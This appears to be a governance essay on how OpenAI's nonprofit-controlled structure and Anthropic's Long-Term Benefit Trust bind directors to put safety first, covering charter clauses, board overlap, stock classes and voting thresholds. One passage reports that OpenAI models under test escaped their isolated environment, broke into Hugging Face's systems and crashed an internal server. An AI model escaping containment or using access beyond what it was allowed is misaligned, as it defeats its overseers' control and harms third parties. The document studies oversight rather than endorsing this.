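A director who considers only the mission may still not put safety first. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director could honestly conclude that a model's medical uses outweigh its dangers. A director could also argue that OpenAI must earn more to stay ahead of less careful rivals. The clause bars directors from considering the stockholders' interest in profit, but it does not clearly bar them from seeking revenue to serve the mission. A drafter who wanted to exclude that argument would have to do so explicitly.

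OpenAI's earlier commercial company had a primary duty to the mission under its operating agreement. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) would have no such duty unless the charter changed the default. OpenAI then changed the default only for safety and security. On everything else, OpenAI Group's directors balance the mission against returns, like the directors of any other PBC.

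Dual directors, who sit on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, must put the mission first on a purely commercial question when they act for the Foundation, but may weigh it against profit when they act for OpenAI Group. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on the two duties from outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer.

No court has tested the clause. It also fits poorly with section 365(a), which requires directors to balance all three interests. A stockholder who lost money because of a safety decision could ask a judge to decide which provision prevails.

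### Which decisions count as safety and security

Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in September that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". The restructuring agreements extend the clause to everything members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role. The SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board, can halt a model release, so the clause applies most clearly to release decisions. Directors deciding whether a model is too dangerous to sell are not allowed to consider the lost sales, but the model's price and advertising budget remain ordinary business decisions.

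Testing inside the company should count too, because the SSC oversees both the development and the deployment of OpenAI's models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Earlier that month the models had crashed an internal server, and OpenAI had patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general had secured commitments about exactly this kind of decision. But employees made these decisions, and the clause binds directors, so its mission-only duty has no direct effect on a choice that never reaches the board.

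It is harder to tell whether the clause covers a military contract. The reliability of a model that helps select targets is a safety question on any normal reading, but whether OpenAI should work for a military at all is an ethical and political question, and executives could plausibly call it a choice of customers. The Delaware Attorney General's announcement (Delaware News, 2025) supports a broader reading, since it describes the clause as covering issues related to OpenAI's technology as well as the enterprise. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose whether the SSC reviewed the deal.

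Advertising probably falls outside the clause. Ads in a chatbot may annoy users or weaken their trust, but directors can weigh those effects against revenue in the ordinary way. The clause might apply if the company used private conversations to target ads at people in a mental health crisis. Lobbying is probably another gap, although a company can profit a great deal from weakening a safety law. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) expresses regret that the clause does not explicitly cover lobbying.

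There is a strong case that the clause covers a chatbot that may harm teenagers. A feature might make teenagers use the product for longer but leave some of them more isolated. California's memorandum separately commits OpenAI to reducing risks to teens, which supports applying the clause even if executives call the feature a matter of product design. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also said when announcing the new structure that the "top priority is, and always will be, protecting our kids" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026). If the clause applies, OpenAI Group's directors may not treat the feature's earnings as a reason to keep it.

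When it is unclear whether a decision is commercial, someone has to classify it before anyone knows which duty applies, and executives who want to consider revenue have a reason to call it commercial. The SSC may be able to settle some cases by taking them up, since the clause covers its members' actions. A new company could avoid many of these disputes by listing the covered decisions in its charter, having directors with no financial stake rule on borderline ones, and treating those as covered until the directors rule.

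### What directors did when the law let them protect others

On questions the clause doesn't cover, OpenAI Group's directors may favour the public but don't have to, and the same is true of Anthropic's directors on every question. More than thirty American states have already tried giving directors this kind of permission through "constituency statutes", many of them passed during the hostile takeovers of the 1980s. These statutes allow directors selling a company to consider employees, suppliers, customers and communities as well as stockholders.

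In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2020) checked whether directors used this freedom. They collected the terms of all 105 sizeable private equity purchases of public companies from 2000 to 2019 in states with such a statute, covering 18 states. Private equity buyers have strong incentives to cut costs, so directors who cared about employees had good reason to bargain on their behalf.

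Stockholders received substantial premiums over the earlier share price. Executives and directors gained on their own shares, and many also secured extra payments or a promise of continued employment. In 95% of the deals, the sellers negotiated no limit on the buyer's freedom to fire employees, and in the few deals with a limit, employees could not enforce it. A few buyers promised to keep a headquarters in place or continue local giving, but these promises were vague and gave the communities no rights.

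The researchers considered four innocent explanations. Directors might have been unsure what the statutes allowed, expected courts to apply *Revlon* anyway, needed stockholders to approve the sale, or believed that stockholders come first. The researchers found all four unlikely and blamed incentives. Directors' pay and careers depend partly on the share price, and a protection that costs the buyer money may lower its offer. Bebchuk and colleagues (2021) later revised the sample to 110 deals in 17 states and reached the same conclusion. Their follow-up, *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID*, covered 122 acquisitions worth more than $800 billion and found that employees again went largely unprotected, even though the pandemic had increased the risks to them.

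*A Test of Stakeholder Governance* (Miazad and Gadinis, 2021) gives a more favourable account of companies that consult outsiders. Miazad and Gadinis argue that companies do so to learn about social risks that their normal monitoring misses, and they tested this through interviews about the pandemic. One of their cases is Clorox, which supplied healthcare facilities while losing share in the consumer market (Gadinis, *A Test of Stakeholder Capitalism*). Listening to outsiders may well improve decisions, but a company that listens because it benefits from the information has not shown that it would give up profit when outsiders' interests conflict with it.

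The merger studies also have limits. The contracts would not show whether a board had quietly turned away a worse buyer. Selling the company is also an unusual decision, because many directors leave soon afterwards and never have to face the employees. And constituency statutes only allow directors to consider the interests of people other than shareholders, whereas a PBC's directors must consider them. I expect this difference to matter less than it seems, since a court will rarely examine how a PBC's directors weighed those interests.

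### The case for a duty that only permits

A duty that permits directors to sacrifice returns for the mission, but doesn't require it, can still protect a board that wants to do so. Suppose two companies bid for an AI developer. One offers $100 billion and plans to close the safety team, and the other offers $90 billion and will keep it. Once the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation have decided to sell control, *Revlon* requires them to pursue the higher price. Directors of a public benefit corporation may take the lower one, and after Cook's ruling their stockholders would struggle to recover the $10 billion difference.

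This partly answers the scholars, cited in the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, who consider the PBC form nearly redundant because the business judgment rule already protects most directors who favour the public. The rule gives an ordinary board plenty of room in daily business but much less in a sale of control, when a mission may be in the greatest danger. A PBC's directors can also record their real reasons in the minutes, without having to present a safety decision as a plan to make money.

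A stricter duty has its own risks. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that benefiting society is too open-ended a goal for a company to reward directors for achieving it. Directors who answer to nobody may then do too little for the mission, or do so much that they harm both the investors and the mission. A charter can reduce this danger by tying the duty to facts that others can check. For example, it might forbid directors to approve a release while independent testers report an unresolved catastrophic risk. The directors would keep their discretion over everything else, but they could not accept that risk in exchange for revenue.

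Permission affects what directors do only if they want to use it. In the deals that Bebchuk and colleagues studied, the directors generally answered to stockholders and gained when the share price rose. Directors chosen by a nonprofit or a trust might use the same freedom differently.

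## Choosing who appoints and removes the directors: OpenAI's nonprofit

The OpenAI Foundation can replace any director of OpenAI Group who puts returns ahead of the mission. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, and several have a stake in companies that do business with it. The Foundation's appointment power therefore protects the mission only if enough of its directors will use it against their colleagues.

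### Class N stock

The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors through its Class N common stock, which nobody else holds. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, it keeps this power as long as it keeps the Class N stock, however much of the company it owns. Its 26% stake consists of ordinary shares, so it could sell all of them and still appoint the whole board. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock or to give another class of stock a new right to vote on directors.

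The Foundation shares the power to remove directors with stockholders. OpenAI states that the Foundation can replace directors "at any time", but Not For Private Gain reports that the company's charter also lets stockholders remove them by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders may remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three of the current nine directors. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, the vote needs about 90% of the remaining shares to pass. The Foundation would then appoint the replacements. Investors are therefore unlikely to take over the board this way, but a director who votes for an expensive delay could still lose their seat.

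OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers will remain in force after the listing.

### Who chooses the Foundation's directors

OpenAI's founders gave the nonprofit a self-perpetuating board, whose members choose their own successors. Under the bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the directors were the nonprofit's only members, and only members could elect or remove directors. Each director faced re-election every year, and the others could remove them at any time, with or without cause. The restructuring agreements gave no outside body the right to fill a seat.

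The original bylaws allowed no more than seven directors and the nonprofit now has 11, so it has changed some of these rules since. It may also have changed the voting rules, so any count of votes under the old bylaws may no longer be correct.

When the restructuring took effect in October 2025, the Foundation had eight directors. Seven were dual directors. The eighth, SSC chair Zico Kolter, was a nonprofit-only director, meaning he sat on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. In July 2026 the Foundation announced two more dual directors: David Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY.

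The restructuring agreements required OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, to have a second director within a year who does not also sit on the board of the company, OpenAI Group. California's version refers to "at least one current" director of the nonprofit, and OpenAI had written that a Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. Both phrases suggest that someone on both boards would give up their seat at OpenAI Group. Delaware's version, in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), only requires that two Foundation directors not serve on the company's board, so the Foundation could comply by appointing someone new.

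On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later worked on testing advanced models for the United States government. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In his government role, he recuses himself from everything concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

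*OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment that critics of the company published in October 2026, says the appointment met the requirement but was the bare minimum, and suggests it may have been a public relations move after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The timing supports that suspicion, but a board that wanted a compliant second director could have found one less worried about catastrophic risk. Some of Christiano's peers also doubt his independence. In a reply to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a fellow safety researcher wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave with little integrity.

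### Counting the votes

Kolter and Christiano are two of the Foundation's 11 directors. If all 11 vote, a majority is six, so the two need votes from four of the nine dual directors to pass any decision. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if OpenAI had removed one dual director from the company's board without appointing anyone.

| | Foundation directors | Nonprofit-only | Votes for a majority | Dual directors needed |
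|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 of 7 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 5 of 9 |
| Since September 2026 | 11 | 2 | 6 | 4 of 9 |
| One director moves, nobody joins | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 of 6 |

The July appointments raised the number of dual directors Kolter needed to win a vote, and Christiano's arrival brought it back to four. Kolter and Christiano are in a slightly better position than Kolter was in 2025 because they have more colleagues to approach. For nonprofit-only directors to hold a majority on the 11-member board, four dual directors would have to give up their seats at OpenAI Group.

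Attendance can change the result because, under the original bylaws, a majority of the directors in office can hold a meeting and a majority of those present decides. If only six attend, four votes are enough, so Kolter and Christiano could win with two dual directors, or four dual directors could outvote the other two. Any two directors may call a special meeting on 48 hours' notice, so Kolter and Christiano could at least force a discussion.

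The rules on removal are more worrying. Acting as the nonprofit's members, directors may elect or remove one another by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice, if as many sign as would be needed to win a vote with every director present. Unless the Foundation has changed this rule, six dual directors could remove Christiano this way. The restructuring agreements would then require them to find another nonprofit-only director, but they could pick someone more likely to agree with them.

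### Dismissing the chief executive

The Foundation's board could once dismiss OpenAI's chief executive by a simple majority. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports that bylaws from October 2025 instead require the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit company's nonemployee directors. The account comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman, the chief executive, is the only employee among OpenAI Group's nine directors, so six of the other eight must vote to dismiss him, and three can block his dismissal. Kolter and Christiano have no vote.

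The Foundation can get round this rule by removing directors from OpenAI Group's board. Suppose Kolter, Christiano and four dual directors want to dismiss Altman, while the other four nonemployee dual directors want to keep him. Altman's opponents have four of the eight votes on OpenAI Group's board, two short of the six they need. But they have six of the 11 votes on the Foundation's board, enough to remove two of his supporters from OpenAI Group's board. They would then have four of the six remaining votes there, exactly the two-thirds required.

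This plan requires four dual directors to expel their colleagues on both boards during a dispute over the chief executive. A simple majority of an independent Foundation board could remove directors much more easily, because its members would not sit on the board whose membership they were voting on.

### What the directors have at stake

Not For Private Gain counts six of the 11 Foundation directors as having business ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds customer service chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large OpenAI customer. An investment firm linked to Adebayo Ogunlesi is a partner in a $30 billion data centre fund. Vélez and Vince run companies that buy OpenAI's products.

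*OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreements, when Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, owned shares in Cerebras. It puts Altman's stake in the fusion company Helion at about $1.7 billion, and OpenAI has discussed buying power from Helion. Altman has holdings totaling more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that deal with OpenAI.

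These interests differ in strength. If OpenAI slowed its training of new models for safety reasons, it would need fewer chips and less electricity, so a director with shares in a supplier could lose money directly. Sierra and Poe depend on OpenAI's models and would probably gain from early access to better ones. The banks' interest looks weaker, because BNY can buy AI from OpenAI's competitors and a bank has its own reasons to want a reliable model. Its chief executive may still prefer a supplier that releases products on time. None of these ties shows that a director voted for private gain.

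The restructuring agreements require most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, meaning they can't be employees or have an interest that could compromise their judgment. But OpenAI Group's board decides which interests could do that. Before the 2026 appointments, OpenAI described every Foundation director except Altman as independent, including Taylor and D'Angelo.

Ordinary rules on conflicts of interest deal mainly with contracts. Under the nonprofit's original bylaws, a deal with a director's company could stand if the director disclosed the interest and a majority of the disinterested directors approved it in good faith, or if the deal was fair to the nonprofit. This works reasonably well for a purchase of chips, but a vote on whether to delay a model may involve no such contract to disclose, even though the delay would lower the value of a director's investments.

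### A charity with $167 billion in one company

The Foundation has far more money at stake than any of its directors. It began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI Group and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, about $167 billion in all. The figures come from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

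A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $14 billion on the equity alone, or $16.7 billion if the rights fell in proportion. The larger figure is around 400 times the $41 million the Foundation gave away in 2025, and more than 16 times the $1 billion it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. Not For Private Gain estimated the equity at about $190 billion after OpenAI's fundraising that March, which would put the loss on equity from a 10% fall at about $19 billion.

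The rights would probably lose more than 10% of their value. They appear to be the warrant that OpenAI describes, which gives the Foundation extra shares after 15 years if the share price has risen more than tenfold. A modest fall in the price makes such a rise less likely, and an option that pays only after that much growth loses value faster than the stock. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could bias the Safety and Security Committee towards speed when caution would be safer for the public.

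A nonprofit with such a stake may not be financially disinterested. Its directors cannot keep the money, unlike investors and executives with stock, but they are responsible for an institution whose wealth depends almost entirely on one company's share price.

The Foundation's charitable work may make the conflict harder to resist. It funds research into diseases, so a director can think of losing $16.7 billion as depriving patients of treatments. A conscientious director who would never risk the public's safety for a bonus might take a small risk to fund those treatments. The mission-only clause in OpenAI Group's charter may not prevent this, because a director could argue that the grants serve the mission.

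The stake also gives the Foundation a reason for caution, because a disaster could destroy OpenAI's value, but every other stockholder has the same reason. A share price cannot fall below zero, so the owner's loss on the stake does not reflect any harm beyond the value of the company.

Because control comes from the Class N stock, one charity could own OpenAI's ordinary shares and make grants while another held the Class N stock and chose the directors. California offers a partial precedent. When nonprofit health insurers there became for-profit companies in the 1990s, their charitable assets went to new foundations, such as the California Endowment, whose boards were separate from the companies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, planned to press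 the Foundation to at least diversify its assets.

The Foundation's shares help it defeat a stockholder vote to remove directors. If it appointed directors but held no shares, it would have to rely on other stockholders to defeat such a vote. A drafter who separates the two roles should therefore also take away the stockholders' power to remove directors.

### The case for putting the same people on both boards

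OpenAI says the boards overlap so that the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success advance together, without "fragmented governance". Directors who approve OpenAI Group's budgets and hear its product plans know what a delay would involve and whether management's account makes sense. A separate board might learn of a dangerous product as late as Axon's ethics board learned of the armed drone. Two boards with different members might also disagree about what the shared mission requires, and executives could exploit that.

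The argument about knowledge is partly right, but directors can get the information without a vote on the company's board. As the SSC's chair, Kolter may attend every OpenAI Group board and committee meeting. He also receives the information its directors regularly receive, along with anything else they get on safety and security. The restructuring agreements guarantee these rights only to the chair, so Christiano's position as an observer is less secure. Giving the same rights to every director who sits only on the nonprofit's board would preserve most of the benefit of overlap. A few directors who sit on both boards could then explain the business to the rest.

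Even with a shared mission, directors who sit on both boards owe a different duty on each. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors end up loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove them becomes "effectively meaningless". The power would then mainly protect the directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft. Special voting rights can entrench a board as well as protect a mission, and the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering them for the nonprofit partly to fend off a takeover bid from Musk.

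Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the charity and the company were "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles". Taylor's testimony in Musk's lawsuit does not help OpenAI's case. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He may only have meant that the company employs the researchers, but he did not mention the nonprofit's job of overseeing the company.

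### Other ways to choose a board

A self-perpetuating board suits a charity that needs protection from investors, because investors cannot vote its members out. It also preserves the first members' loyalties. Nine dual directors can keep choosing people like themselves, as could a majority of nonprofit-only directors. Founders who want this model should decide the mix of dual and nonprofit-only directors before appointing the first board.

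Outside bodies could elect some directors instead. For example, a scientific academy, a group of universities and a consumer organisation might each fill two seats. No faction on the board could then replace all its critics, but the electors might know little about AI, and OpenAI could influence them through grants. In 2025 OpenAI convened a commission of nonprofit leaders, including the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, to advise on its charitable work. The commission asked for a clearer separation between the charitable mission and the business, then disbanded. A permanent body with the right to nominate directors would have had more influence.

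Fixed terms protect directors after they take their seats. Under the original bylaws, a director who opposed the majority could be removed within a week or lose the next annual election. A single six-year term, with removal only for misconduct or incapacity, would end both threats. The drawback is that the board could not easily replace a lazy or mistaken director, so the initial choice would matter more.

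Recusal rules, which keep directors with a conflict out of a decision, need careful drafting. Suppose the six directors with business ties recuse themselves from a vote to remove an OpenAI Group director. Under the original bylaws, if they leave the room, the remaining five are too few to hold a meeting. If they stay and abstain, they still count as present, so the motion needs six votes but only five directors can vote. A better rule would count only directors without a conflict toward the quorum and the majority. Three votes out of five would then be enough, so Kolter and Christiano would need one ally. But recusal cannot remove the conflict created by the Foundation's own stake, because every director is responsible for that stake.

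The Foundation also needs its own lawyers. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed the memorandum with California on the nonprofit's behalf. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has separate counsel. If Kolter and Christiano wanted to know whether they could remove a colleague from OpenAI Group's board, they would need advice from a lawyer whose job did not depend on that company.

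## Finding out who can overrule or abolish the board: Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trustees own no stock in the company and don't sit on its board, so they avoid the two main conflicts at the OpenAI Foundation. They can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. But other people can change or end the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changed who those people are likely to be.

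### The trustees

The Trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains from that group. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. According to Lichtenberg, the other trustees by October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty.

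The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the trustees must give a committee of Anthropic's board advance notice of an appointment. In 2023 Morley and colleagues also described a duty to consult the directors and the chief executive. The company can therefore argue against a candidate but has no vote. Short terms make it easy for the trustees to drop an inactive colleague, but a trustee who wants to confront the company must also keep the other trustees' support at every renewal.

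Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but the first trustees had more expertise in it than the current ones. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, looked at the membership in mid-2026, before Stubbs joined. He thought the trustees covered national security and economic disruption well, but the danger of losing control of AI less well, although Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of that danger. After reading Anthropic's October filing, Mowshowitz similarly thought that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Trustees can choose good directors without being able to run a safety test themselves, but they have to notice when a director has accepted a weak test.

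### Four of seven directors

The Trust holds one share of Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove the directors in four seats. The share never expires. The table shows who held each seat shortly before the stock market listing and who holds it now. The earlier names come from *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

| Who elected them before the listing | Directors on October 7, 2026 | Who elects them now |
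|---|---|---|
| The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one empty seat | The Trust, with a further approval for one seat |
| Holders of common stock | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | All voting stockholders, with a majority for the founders |
| Investors with voting preferred stock | Yasmin Razavi | All voting stockholders, with a majority for the founders |

The Trust took almost three years to appoint a majority of the board. It appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that its appointees now formed a majority. Kreps resigned on May 22.

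Outsiders could not easily tell which directors made up the majority. When Liddell joined in February, Anthropic did not say who had appointed him. Kingston first counted him as the Trust's choice, then thought Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, while loops concluded by elimination that it was Liddell. If people who study the company closely have to guess which directors answer to the Trust, they will struggle to judge whether those directors behave differently from the others.

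The empty seat left the Trust's directors without a majority. If the three of them had wanted to delay a model in the summer of 2026, and the Amodeis and Razavi had wanted to release it, the vote would have been three to three. Under the certificate of incorporation that loops examined, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director without a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would have decided the matter. The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but it was still empty on October 7, four and a half months after Kreps left.

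Since the listing, investors no longer have a seat of their own. Stockholders now elect three directors in a general vote that the founders control, and the Trust elects the other four. Zinner notes that one of those four needs an additional approval. If the Trust could not get that approval, it would fill only three seats, the same number as the founders, and would lose its majority. loops also found signs in the certificate that the Trust was party to a private voting agreement, which loops thought might restrict whom the Trust appoints.

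*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they think a model is going on sale too early, they can urge the directors they appointed to object, or they can replace them. The directors must still decide for themselves how to balance profit against the mission. Finding a new director took the Trust months in 2026, but executives can release a model in a day. The Trust therefore has to choose, before a dispute arises, directors who will stand firm.

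### Five classes of stock

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the seven co-founders a special class of stock with voting control over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company then filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The share classes described at the front of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) hardly changed in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three weeks later. The main difference is that the company would create its employees' stock just before the offering closed instead of upon closing.

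On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced the offering at $83 a share, with trading to begin on Nasdaq the next day. On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion. It also sold $26 billion of stock privately to seven technology companies, most of them its suppliers.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote on general matters | Claim on profits |
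|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other stockholders | 49.9% between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | No |
| T | The Trust | None, but it elects the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None, but it votes on certain limited matters | No |

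The founders vote the single Class F share as a group. If no majority agrees, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without reducing the 50.1%, and a co-founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the group votes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The Class F share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founders can name confidential, ranked successors, so founder control could include people whose names are not public. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

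Outside investors have very little voting power under this arrangement. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%, but neither stake carries a vote on general matters. The public owns voting shares but cannot win a vote that the founders oppose. An investor who wants Anthropic to sell a model sooner cannot elect directors who would do so.

Some of the same companies also have financial influence over Anthropic. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the year from September 30, 2026, nearly all of them for computing. Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If the board delayed a model, Anthropic could miss such a target and lose access to money it had planned to use. Zinner is right that contract terms do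 not show that any supplier has pressured Anthropic. The roughly $117 billion the company kept from the sales also makes it less dependent on any one supplier for now.

### Who can change or end the Trust

Morley and colleagues described three ways to make a major change to the Trust. The trustees could agree on it with the stockholders. They could also agree on it with the directors, but only until the Trust could elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could use the failsafe vote to change or end the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the Trust gained power, on the theory that the company would by then have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

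Neither the lawyers nor Anthropic specified the voting threshold in 2023. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists it as 75% of voting power for the period up to November 2025. Under the rule the wiki drew on, majorities of particular classes of stock could also suffice. The rule excluded non-voting preferred shares and the Trust's own stock from the count. Later reports put the threshold at 85%.

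The September 2026 version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the public document that sets out its classes of stock, contained no way for stockholders to override the Trust when loops checked it. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. Someone who read only the certificate would have concluded that the trustees were safe. loops reasoned that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

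Anthropic filed that agreement on October 26 as an exhibit to its prospectus, along with the founders' agreement. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and the employees can together overrule the Trust. That group differs from the one Anthropic described in 2023, when the failsafe was supposed to protect stockholders from the trustees.

### How many votes the founders need

If ending the Trust required 85% of all general votes as they stand after the offering, the founders would need support from Class A shareholders. The founders cast 50.1% of the votes through their Class F share, so they would need another 34.9 of the 49.9 percentage points that belong to Class A, or about 70% of the Class A vote. With a lower threshold, they would need a much smaller share of that vote.

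| Share of general votes needed | Points the founders lack | Share of the Class A vote they need |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 16.6 | 33% |
| 75% | 24.9 | 50% |
| 85% | 34.9 | 70% |

The founders would already have some of those Class A votes. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, or nearly 1.7 billion in total. There are probably around 12 billion Class A shares, judging from the total number of shares and the size of the non-voting stakes. On that estimate, the founders' own shares add about 7 points, bringing them to 57%. They would then need 28 of the remaining 43 points, or about 65% of everyone else's votes. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under permanent proxies, so the founders would need slightly fewer votes from others.

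Investors cannot reach any of these thresholds alone. Even if every holder outside the founders' group voted to end the Trust, they would have less than 49.9%. Under such a rule, the founders' majority protects the Trust from investors as long as the founders want to keep it.

Class E stock has no general vote, so it doesn't count toward the 85%. But if the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' support, as Mowshowitz concludes, the 70% figure no longer matters, and the outcome depends on how much of the staff they must persuade. If they needed three-quarters of the Class E votes, employees with just over a quarter could block them. If a simple majority were enough, the Trust's defenders would need half. Anyone assessing the Trust should therefore look up the employee threshold in the trust agreement first.

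The company also has some influence over who these voters are. It decides whom to hire, and Rijo reports that employees lose their voting stock if they join a competitor. A safety researcher who leaves in protest for a rival laboratory would therefore lose a vote that could have protected the trustees.

### Powerless trustees or reckless ones

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the failsafe might leave the trustees with no real power. Outsiders could not judge the failsafe without knowing its share thresholds, and a few large investors might hold enough shares to reach them. The company and some stockholders could also go to court to enforce the trust agreement, but Anthropic had not explained what that would involve.

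Suppose the Trust's four directors outvote the other three and postpone a model that would earn $5 billion in its first year. The founders then win over enough employees to end the Trust's right to elect directors, and fill the four seats themselves. The new board releases the model. Trustees who expected this might never support the delay, so the failsafe could prevent it without being used.

The listing has partly resolved Stein-Perlman's concern. Amazon and Google together hold more than a quarter of Anthropic's stock, but they have no general votes, so they cannot lead an investor revolt. The trustees now have more reason to worry about the founders.

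Fortune (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors can terminate the Trust as a failsafe, though the tension between mission and profit remains. They worry more broadly that directors who answer to nobody may harm both the investors and the mission, and that worry applies to trustees as well. Four trustees whom no stockholder elected could install directors who halt every sale because of a mistaken theory of risk. Anthropic would then lose the revenue that pays for its safety research, and a less careful rival would gain its customers. Without the failsafe, the mistake might last for years because the trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic defended the failsafe more modestly in 2023, arguing that people rarely get such an experimental design right the first time.

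This is a good argument for having some way to end the Trust, but its strength depends on who can use that power. Investors scattered across many funds would find it hard to organise a supermajority over one delayed model. They might manage it after years of losses, which is roughly when a failsafe should work. The founders work with the employees and can organise a vote much faster. They also include the chief executive, whom the Trust's directors supervise and might want to dismiss. If the founders and employees hold the deciding votes, management can use the failsafe much more easily than the investors whom Fried and Reiter wanted to protect.

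The founders may well deserve the power. They created the Trust voluntarily, before they had most of their investors, have promised to give away most of their wealth, and could be more faithful to the mission than any investor or trustee. But the Trust adds the most protection when the founders are wrong, and they could then be the ones deciding whether it survives.

The trust agreement can keep a failsafe without giving management control of it. It could exclude executives' votes and require six months between a proposal to end the Trust and the vote. Safety decisions made before the proposal would stand until the vote. The agreement could also give trustees the right to publish their reasons, so that stockholders and employees knew which decision had started the dispute. Investors could still act against trustees who were ruining the company, but a chief executive could not use the failsafe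 to save a release planned for the following month.

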